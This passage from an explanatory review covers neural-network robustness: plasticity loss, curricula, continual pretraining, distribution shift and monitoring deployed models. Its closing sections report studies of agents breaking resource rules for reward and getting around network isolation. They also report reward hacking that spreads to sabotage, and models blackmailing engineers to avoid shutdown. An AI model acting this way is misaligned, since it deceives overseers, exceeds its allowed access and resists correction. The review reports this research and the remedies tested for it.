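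Igl and colleagues call this the legacy feature hypothesis. It predicts that half-useful features do more lasting harm than useless ones, because training does not favour keeping useless features. To test this, they trained networks for 700 passes on damaged data and then for 800 passes on the correct data. After the first stage, they measured how accurate a classifier could be using only the features learned so far. Networks whose features allowed about 30% accuracy recovered well, but those whose features allowed about 60% ended up clearly worse. Achille and colleagues' finding that blur does more harm than random noise fits the same pattern.

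The damage was in the network's features. Its answers on the training images were 99.8% correct and, as one would expect, when Igl and colleagues trained a new network to copy those answers, it generalised as well as one trained normally.

In reinforcement learning, the data change even if the environment does not. At first an agent sees only the start of a game, but as it improves it reaches later parts. Its estimates of future reward, which guide its training, change as well. Igl and colleagues therefore regularly replace the agent's network with a new one that has learned to imitate the old one on recent data. Because the old agent is competent by then, the new network learns from data that change less.

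This method improved average scores on new levels across six Procgen games. In one of them, Climber, test scores rose without any improvement on the training levels, as the hypothesis predicts if the new network has better features. But the evidence is indirect, because copying a network into a new one can improve accuracy even when the data never change.

### Loss of plasticity

The networks described so far could still fit their final training data. After its training data has changed many times, a network can also become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, which differs from catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a language model trains on English, then French, then German. It is forgetting if its English gets much worse while it trains on French, and it has lost plasticity if it learns German less well than it could have earlier.

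Researchers have connected loss of plasticity with three changes inside networks. The first is that units become inactive. For example, a ReLU unit that computes max(0, 0.5x − 1) outputs zero for every input x between 0 and 1. Small changes to its weights do not affect the output, so gradient descent does not update the weights, and the unit stays inactive unless its inputs change.

Growing weights also slow learning. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. This matters most in networks that rescale their internal signals, where the output depends mainly on the relative sizes of the weights.

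A network can also lose diversity when many of its units respond to inputs in nearly the same way. Two units whose outputs always rise and fall together provide only one feature, so a layer with 512 units may provide far fewer than 512 features for a new task.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks, one after another. In each task, the network had to tell two ImageNet classes apart, with 1,200 training images, 200 test images and 250 passes through the training data. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear classifier or worse. The tasks did not become harder on average, so the networks must have become worse at learning.

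In another experiment, a ResNet learned to classify CIFAR-100 images while the number of classes grew from 5 to 100 in steps of five. At first it did better than a network trained from random weights on the same classes, but after about 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. A few changes to the data can therefore help before further changes do harm. Forgetting does not explain the lower accuracy, because the images of earlier classes stayed in the training set. The training used random crops and flips, a penalty on large weights and a varying learning rate, so these modern methods did not remove the harm that Ash and Adams found.

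Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, an agent trained with PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. With constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The changes in the agent's own behaviour were therefore enough to cause the collapse.

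### Replacing little-used units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds the following steps to each ordinary training step:

1. Update a usefulness score for every hidden unit. The new score is 0.99 × the old score + 0.01 × the size of the unit's output × the sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights.
2. Leave out units that are too new to judge.
3. At a very low rate, replace the unit with the lowest score in each layer. The replacement gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

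The new unit does not affect the network's output until it has learned something, because its outgoing weights are zero. It also starts with a usefulness score of zero, so without the second step the procedure would soon replace it again. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the procedure replaced about one unit in the last hidden layer every 200 steps.

This prevented the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100, while shrink and perturb only reduced it. In the ant experiments, combining continual backpropagation with a small penalty on large weights let the agent keep adapting with little or no loss.

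The results of Dohare and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that lasting learning needs a random component in addition to gradient descent. On the ImageNet tasks, a network trained with a penalty on large weights, which has no random component, kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. On the ant task, the penalty alone did worse than the penalty combined with random replacement, because it made the weights too small. Random replacement is therefore useful, but it may not always be necessary.

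### From easy to hard examples

The data can also change by design, as in a curriculum, which presents easy examples first and harder ones later. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) tested many ways of ordering and pacing the examples, with more than 25,000 models on four image datasets. Curricula did not help in standard training, but an order from easy to hard could help when training time was short or some labels were wrong.

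One likely reason that ordering the examples doesn't help in standard training is that networks already learn them in a fairly consistent order, even when the data arrive at random. With enough time, they also see every example often. Mislabelled examples tend to look difficult, so an easy-to-hard order postpones them and may help for the same reason as early stopping. The experiments covered only image classification, and the paper warns against applying the results to very different tasks.

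*Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) agrees that deep networks have mostly gained little from curricula. In its artificial task, where the amount of noise defines difficulty exactly, a curriculum lowered test loss and sped up learning, but only within an intermediate range of noise.

Curricula look more promising in language-model pretraining, where a model may see most of its text only once. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separates the effect of order from that of leaving out difficult text. In three cases where a curriculum gave its best results before the end of training, the experimenters trained a new model on the text used up to that point, shuffled. This model did better than one trained on a random sample of all the text, but worse than the one that saw the same text in order, so selection and order both contributed. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit because it used each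 ordered run's best point.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that ordering text by linguistic difficulty made training more stable in small models but made less difference in larger ones. The ordering also changed which sources the text came from at each stage, so the effect may not be due to difficulty alone.

### Language models trained in stages

Many developers of language models now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining, with a larger share of specialised text such as code. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varied when this stage began, from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens into pretraining, and the share of specialised text, from 10% to 80%. Starting early with 80% code gave the best results on code, but a high share was harmful when the stage began late. A developer therefore cannot make up for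 a late start simply by adding more code. An early start may also help if it gives the model more code in total.

Forgetting remains a clear problem at this scale. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion weights on 114 collections of web pages, in the order they were released between May 2013 and July 2024. Depending on the run, half or a quarter of the text came from the first month, and the rest was split equally among the later collections. Models that trained only on new pages became much worse at predicting old ones. Changing the learning rate or penalising large changes to the model did not do enough to prevent this.

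Replay, which mixes old text into each instalment, worked much better. When half of each instalment came from earlier months and the learning rate was suitable, one continually trained model nearly matched a series of seven models trained from random weights at intervals of about two years. It used 440 billion tokens, compared with 1.16 trillion for the series. Giving every month an equal share worked less well, because by the hundredth month only 1% of the text was new.

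Remembering old text is not always desirable. Replay lowered performance on Stack Overflow programming questions and on the documentation of PyTorch, a software library that changes quickly, but it helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a more stable library. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) similarly describes forgetting as dependent on the training conditions rather than an inevitable result of further training.

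### Plasticity in language models

The evidence that large language models lose plasticity is weaker than the evidence that they forget. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 to 314 million weights, excluding token embeddings. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, then repeated the cycle with new samples. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

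Training on other languages at first helped all but the smallest models learn Vietnamese, but later made every model worse at learning it. The decline began after the first cycle for models with 5 and 12 million weights, but only after the seventh for one with 83 million. The effect was small enough that differences between the languages hid it in some measurements. Three small models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so abrupt changes are not necessary for the loss. The model with 27 million weights became worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

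The researchers fitted a formula for the number of 5-billion-token instalments before the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.8269

For a model with 1 billion weights, the formula gives about 360 instalments, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 8 billion weights it gives about 10 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, so that model might already be past the predicted point. But the formula comes from only eight models, the largest of which had 314 million weights, and it doesn't predict whether the loss would be large enough to matter.

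Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that pretraining a model with 1 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion improved the model before fine-tuning but made it worse afterwards. The fine-tuned model scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and did worse on several general tests. A model with 7 billion weights did not show this problem when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

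Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made the performance of smaller models more sensitive to changes in their weights. Random weight noise of a fixed size and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate both did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. The damage eventually outweighed the benefit of further pretraining. The harm from fine-tuning is partly forgetting, so it is not direct evidence that the models could no longer learn.

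The internal changes seen in image classifiers do not fully explain why language models become worse at learning. In a model with 53 million weights, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found a layer where more than 95% of the units were nearly inactive. But the share of such units did not keep rising in the model with 12 million weights, which lost the most plasticity of the three they examined closely. In a model with 106 million weights, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning got worse.

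Starting again from random weights is also a poor solution for language models. *FIRE* (2026) reports that longer initial pretraining made a model worse at a second stage of pretraining, but that resetting all its weights gave even worse results. A full reset discards everything the model learned in the first stage.

Stronger weight decay during pretraining looks more practical. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. On reasoning tasks, the best weight decay was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 for one trained on 140, compared with the usual 0.1. For the model trained longest, 0.1 gave the lowest loss after pretraining but 0.3 gave better results after fine-tuning, so pretraining loss alone would have led to the wrong choice.

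## Deploying models where conditions keep changing

Conditions keep changing after a developer deploys a model. A hospital buys a new scanner, a wildlife survey moves its cameras, and an office assistant loses permission to use a service.

### Losses across hospitals, cameras and regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten data sets with shifts that occur in real applications. It compares ordinary training with group DRO, IRM and CORAL, which penalises differences between sources in the averages and covariances of a network's features. The table covers five of the data sets.

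| Task and shift | Without the shift | Under the shift | Best of the three other methods under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Animal species, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Land use in satellite images, later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% |
| Code completion, new software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |

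(The animal score, macro F1, combines missed and false identifications for each species and averages over species.)

These training sets were already varied; the code, for example, came from more than 5,300 projects. Variety therefore did not prevent the losses, although they might have been larger with a single source. The specialised methods clearly helped only with toxic comments, where the training data included the groups on which the models were later evaluated.

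Such a loss is hard to measure fairly because the new test data may simply be harder. A model that scores 80% on European wheat fields and 65% on American ones may do worse on the American fields because the plants there stand closer together, for instance. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test set fixed and change the training data. For wheat, they replaced some of the training images with images from the test regions, which raised the score on those regions from 49.6% to 63.3%. The satellite comparison in the table works the same way, so its 16-point difference also measures how much examples from the target distribution improve the score. The hospital comparison doesn't keep the test set fixed, so some of its 23-point loss could come from harder slides.

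Koh and colleagues chose data sets with large drops in performance, so these figures do not describe a typical shift. They also examined object recognition in driving scenes from different locations and found no appreciable drop, which leaves little for varied training to improve.

### Losses over time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) trained models on older data and tested them on newer data. The table compares ordinary training with training on each period in turn, and with a version of CORAL that treats overlapping time windows as separate sources.

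| Task | Ordinary, training period | Ordinary, later period | Each period in turn, later period | CORAL, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in school yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 77.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 49.4 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 57.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 | 78.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
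| Research field of a paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 42.3 |

The scores are accuracies in percent, except when predicting deaths, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Ordinary training lost between 4 and 18 points. The average loss was 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores, which is less than the 20% reported in the paper's abstract.

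None of the 13 methods that Yao and colleagues tested was consistently better than ordinary training. CORAL scored 5 points higher than ordinary training at predicting hospital deaths, but this gain is uncertain because ordinary training's score on that task had a standard deviation of 9 points over three runs.

The number of years since training is a poor measure of how much the data have shifted. Models trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 did better on photos from 1991 to 1996 than on photos from 1981 to 1986. Replacing a model on a fixed schedule can therefore be too slow in one decade and more frequent than necessary in another.

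### What the developer knows beforehand

If developers can simulate a disturbance, they can train on it, as NoisyAgent did with tool failures. If they know only the general kind of change, such as a move to another hospital, training on data from several hospitals may help. The results above show that this often fails, so developers should test whether it helps.

When the relation between inputs and answers changes, a model cannot learn the new answers from past data. Yao and colleagues give the example of papers on attacks against neural networks, which at first belonged mainly to computer security and later became more common in machine learning. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 old titles of such papers, 900 of them from security, and 80% of new ones are from machine learning. If it weights all titles equally, it needs more than 1,333 new ones before machine learning becomes the more common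 answer. A majority vote among just 20 new titles would pick machine learning more than 99% of the time.

Methods that look for stable cues can perform worse than ordinary training because they may favour a cue that was stable throughout the past. On the paper-title task, a version of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) scored 35.8%, compared with 45.9% for ordinary training and 50.3% for training on each period in turn.

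The same emphasis on recent data lowered accuracy on satellite images by about 10 points, more than twice the loss from the shift itself. A likely reason is that the old images were still useful, since an old picture of a park still shows what a park looks like. Developers need to know whether old labels are still correct before they decide how much weight to give the old data.

### A comparison that a deployer can run

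Published results rarely match a particular application closely enough to settle whether to train with noise. A deployer can find out by training three versions of the same model, one on clean data, one on data with the expected disturbance, and one on an equal mixture of the two. Each version should get the same number of training steps and tuning trials. The deployer then tests all three on clean data, on data with the expected disturbance, and on data with a disturbance absent from all three training sets. Suppose the results are as follows.

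| Training | Clean test | Expected disturbance | Withheld disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| Disturbed | 82% | 78% | 62% |
| Mixed | 88% | 76% | 70% |

The best training method depends on how often the disturbance occurs in use. If it affects a share q of cases, clean training is right on 90 − 30q percent of all cases, disturbed training on 82 − 4q percent and mixed training on 88 − 12q percent. Clean training is therefore best when q is below 11%, mixed training when it is between 11% and 75%, and disturbed training when it is above 75%.

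The withheld disturbance should differ in kind from the expected one, since training on one corruption can fail to protect against another. For linear models, Rajput proves that stability under the disturbances a developer tests does not guarantee stability under those that occur in deployment. The withheld test also loses its value if developers use it to choose settings. Koh and colleagues avoided this by using different wildlife cameras for training, choosing settings and the final test.

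Detecting a small difference between models takes a large test set. If each model answers a separate set of 1,000 clean cases, the 2-point difference between clean and mixed training has a standard error of 1.4 points and could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 cases each, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. The deployer should also repeat the training several times. On tissue slides from the new hospital, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs of the same method, so comparing single runs could favour the wrong method.

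If labels from the new setting are affordable, it is worth adding a fourth version that replaces some of the old examples with labelled ones from that setting. Comparing it with the other versions shows whether money is better spent on labels or on simulated noise.

### Monitoring and retraining

A model can be accurate at launch and fail later without any visible fault. Yao and colleagues describe a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It worked very well in 2008, but in 2013 the same model predicted double the true incidence. People could detect the error because they had independent figures for flu cases.

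Software can compare new inputs with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ, as in the medical-imaging method described at the beginning. Such an alarm is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen, because many changes in the inputs are harmless. The software can also miss the most serious changes. If the correct answers change but the distribution of inputs stays the same, a monitor that tracks only inputs and predictions cannot detect the change.

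A regular sample of correctly labelled cases closes this gap. A hundred labels are enough to reveal a loss as large as the one between hospitals, since the standard error at 70% accuracy is then about 4.6 points. For a 4-point loss like the one on satellite images, the deployer needs about 600 labels just to reduce the standard error to half the loss. Some labels become available without extra work, as when a hospital knows after 15 days whether a patient has returned, but others, such as a tumour diagnosis, need an expert's time.

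When labelled data confirm that a model's performance has dropped, retraining on only the newest data is risky, as the satellite results show. The right amount of older data to include depends on how fast the subject changes, as the experiments on dated web pages show. A sensible way to choose the amount is to train models with different shares of older data and compare them on the latest labelled sample, held out from training.

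### Predicting accuracy without labels

Because labels are expensive, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from a model's behaviour on unlabelled data. One method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar test cases above it matches the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model is right on 90% of familiar cases, 90% of them will exceed the threshold. If only 75% of new cases exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 75%. Another method measures how often different models agree, and a third measures how clearly a network's features separate into groups.

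In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models on 29 shifted data sets. They scored how well each method ranked the models, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relation and −1 is a reversed ranking. They called a method effective on a data set if it scored above 0.7.

| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models | Separation of features | Effective methods out of ten |
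|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial corruptions) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 0.78 | 1 |

The methods work well on the artificial corruptions that earlier papers mostly used, but much less reliably on natural shifts. Ranking models by how much they agree with each other worked almost perfectly on corrupted images, but tended to put the worse models higher on both medical data sets. Ranking them by feature separation worked well on the medical data sets and poorly on wildlife data. Without labels, a deployer has no reliable way to know which method to trust.

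Yu and colleagues suggest that spurious features cause many of the failures by making models confident in wrong answers. For example, in a set of celebrity portraits where most blond people are women, models confidently classify blond men as not blond. The methods did much better when the researchers checked one image class at a time, with no strong spurious feature present.

Label-free estimates can rank models correctly while getting their accuracy wrong, so even a high ranking score would not be enough for an alarm system. If two models are 80% and 70% accurate, estimates of 95% and 90% rank them perfectly but are 15 and 20 points too high. These estimates can help decide which cases to label first, but they can't replace the labelled sample.

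### Safe conduct on unfamiliar tasks

A software agent that learns to work safely, for instance by staying within a spending limit, may not do so on new tasks even if its skills carry over. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents included a network that flew a simulated quadcopter and a language model that handled customer records. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

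Slutzky and colleagues explain this by arguing that behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way when it has to be safe. Suppose a drone flies straight to its destination. If the destination moves by a metre, the route hardly changes. But if the drone has to avoid a restricted area, the same move can make it better to pass on the left instead of the right. They prove a version of this for a class of linear control problems, where the best controller can change much faster with the task when it has to withstand disturbances. Their experiments measured how closely agents copied their teachers, so we can't tell from the results how many accidents would follow.

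Even rewards that measure an agent's work correctly can also teach it to break rules. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built office and software tasks that an agent can complete within the rules but can earn more reward on by breaking them. In one, extra calls to an outside service produce more real output but exceed the authorised allowance. When 25% of the training tasks contained such conflicts, a small Qwen model broke the rules for more reward in 97.9% of attempts at a task of this type after 128 training updates. Shen connects this with the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents looking for task solutions got around network isolation and entered other organisations' systems.

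Shen's remedy subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the record of the task contains a violation. If the best result within the rules is worth 0.6 and the best violation 0.9, any penalty above 0.3 makes following the rules the better strategy. Shen used a penalty of 1. A model trained this way on resource limits also followed the rules more often in workflows where the required evidence and approvals changed during the task. On 32 unseen tasks, it finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on task reward alone. Both models completed all the work.

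The method relies on detecting violations, which is easy in these tasks because the software records every relevant action. With a penalty of 1 and the rewards above, a checker that misses violations at random has to catch more than 30% of them. The experiments with faulty answer checkers showed that systematic misses are more dangerous than random ones.

### Reward hacking and varied safety training

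A model hacks its reward when it earns the reward without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists three remedies that worked in their study: preventing the hacks, making safety training more diverse, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting.

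Diversity matters because ordinary safety training consists largely of conversations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks, so a developer who tested only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

Attempts to reproduce the spread from reward hacking to wider misbehaviour have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models with up to 120 billion weights. The models consistently learned to hack, but only some became more widely misaligned. Telling them that hacking was acceptable had no measurable benefit.

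In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to hack became more likely to blackmail people or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios, while those trained on a version without the loopholes did not. Here, an instruction that described hacking as acceptable did prevent hacking from leading to this other behaviour.

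The researchers also tried to protect the model by first training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as useful for finding weaknesses. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged, but after learning to hack it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its combined misbehaviour score was 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. A model's statements about its conduct are therefore a poor guide to how later training will change that conduct.

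*Countdown-Code* reports that models learned reward hacking when only 1% of the example solutions used for fine-tuning contained it, and that later reinforcement learning strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task. Varied safety training therefore does not replace closing loopholes and checking the fine-tuning examples.

*SIGMA* (2026) provides the best evidence that chat training can carry over to agent tasks. It trained models only on single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas, yet the rate of misbehaviour in an agent test fell from 79.1% to 3.8% with fine-tuning on examples and to 9.0% with reinforcement learning. Training on STAR-1, another carefully selected set of safety examples, lowered the rate only to 27.2%, so the content of the conversations evidently matters as well as their format.

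Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* supports the same conclusion. It examines a test in which earlier models had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Adding varied tool descriptions and system instructions to simple chat training made models improve somewhat faster on such tests, although none of the training tasks required the tools. Training on documents about the intended values and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut misbehaviour by more than a factor of three.

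*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) instead trained directly on agent tasks, using 15,222 tasks with 323 tools in 16 areas, and reports better safety without a loss of general usefulness. The gain could come from the amount of training as much as from its variety. A developer could separate the two by training one model on many kinds of task and another on the same number of tasks from a single area, then testing both agents with tools and permissions that were new to them.
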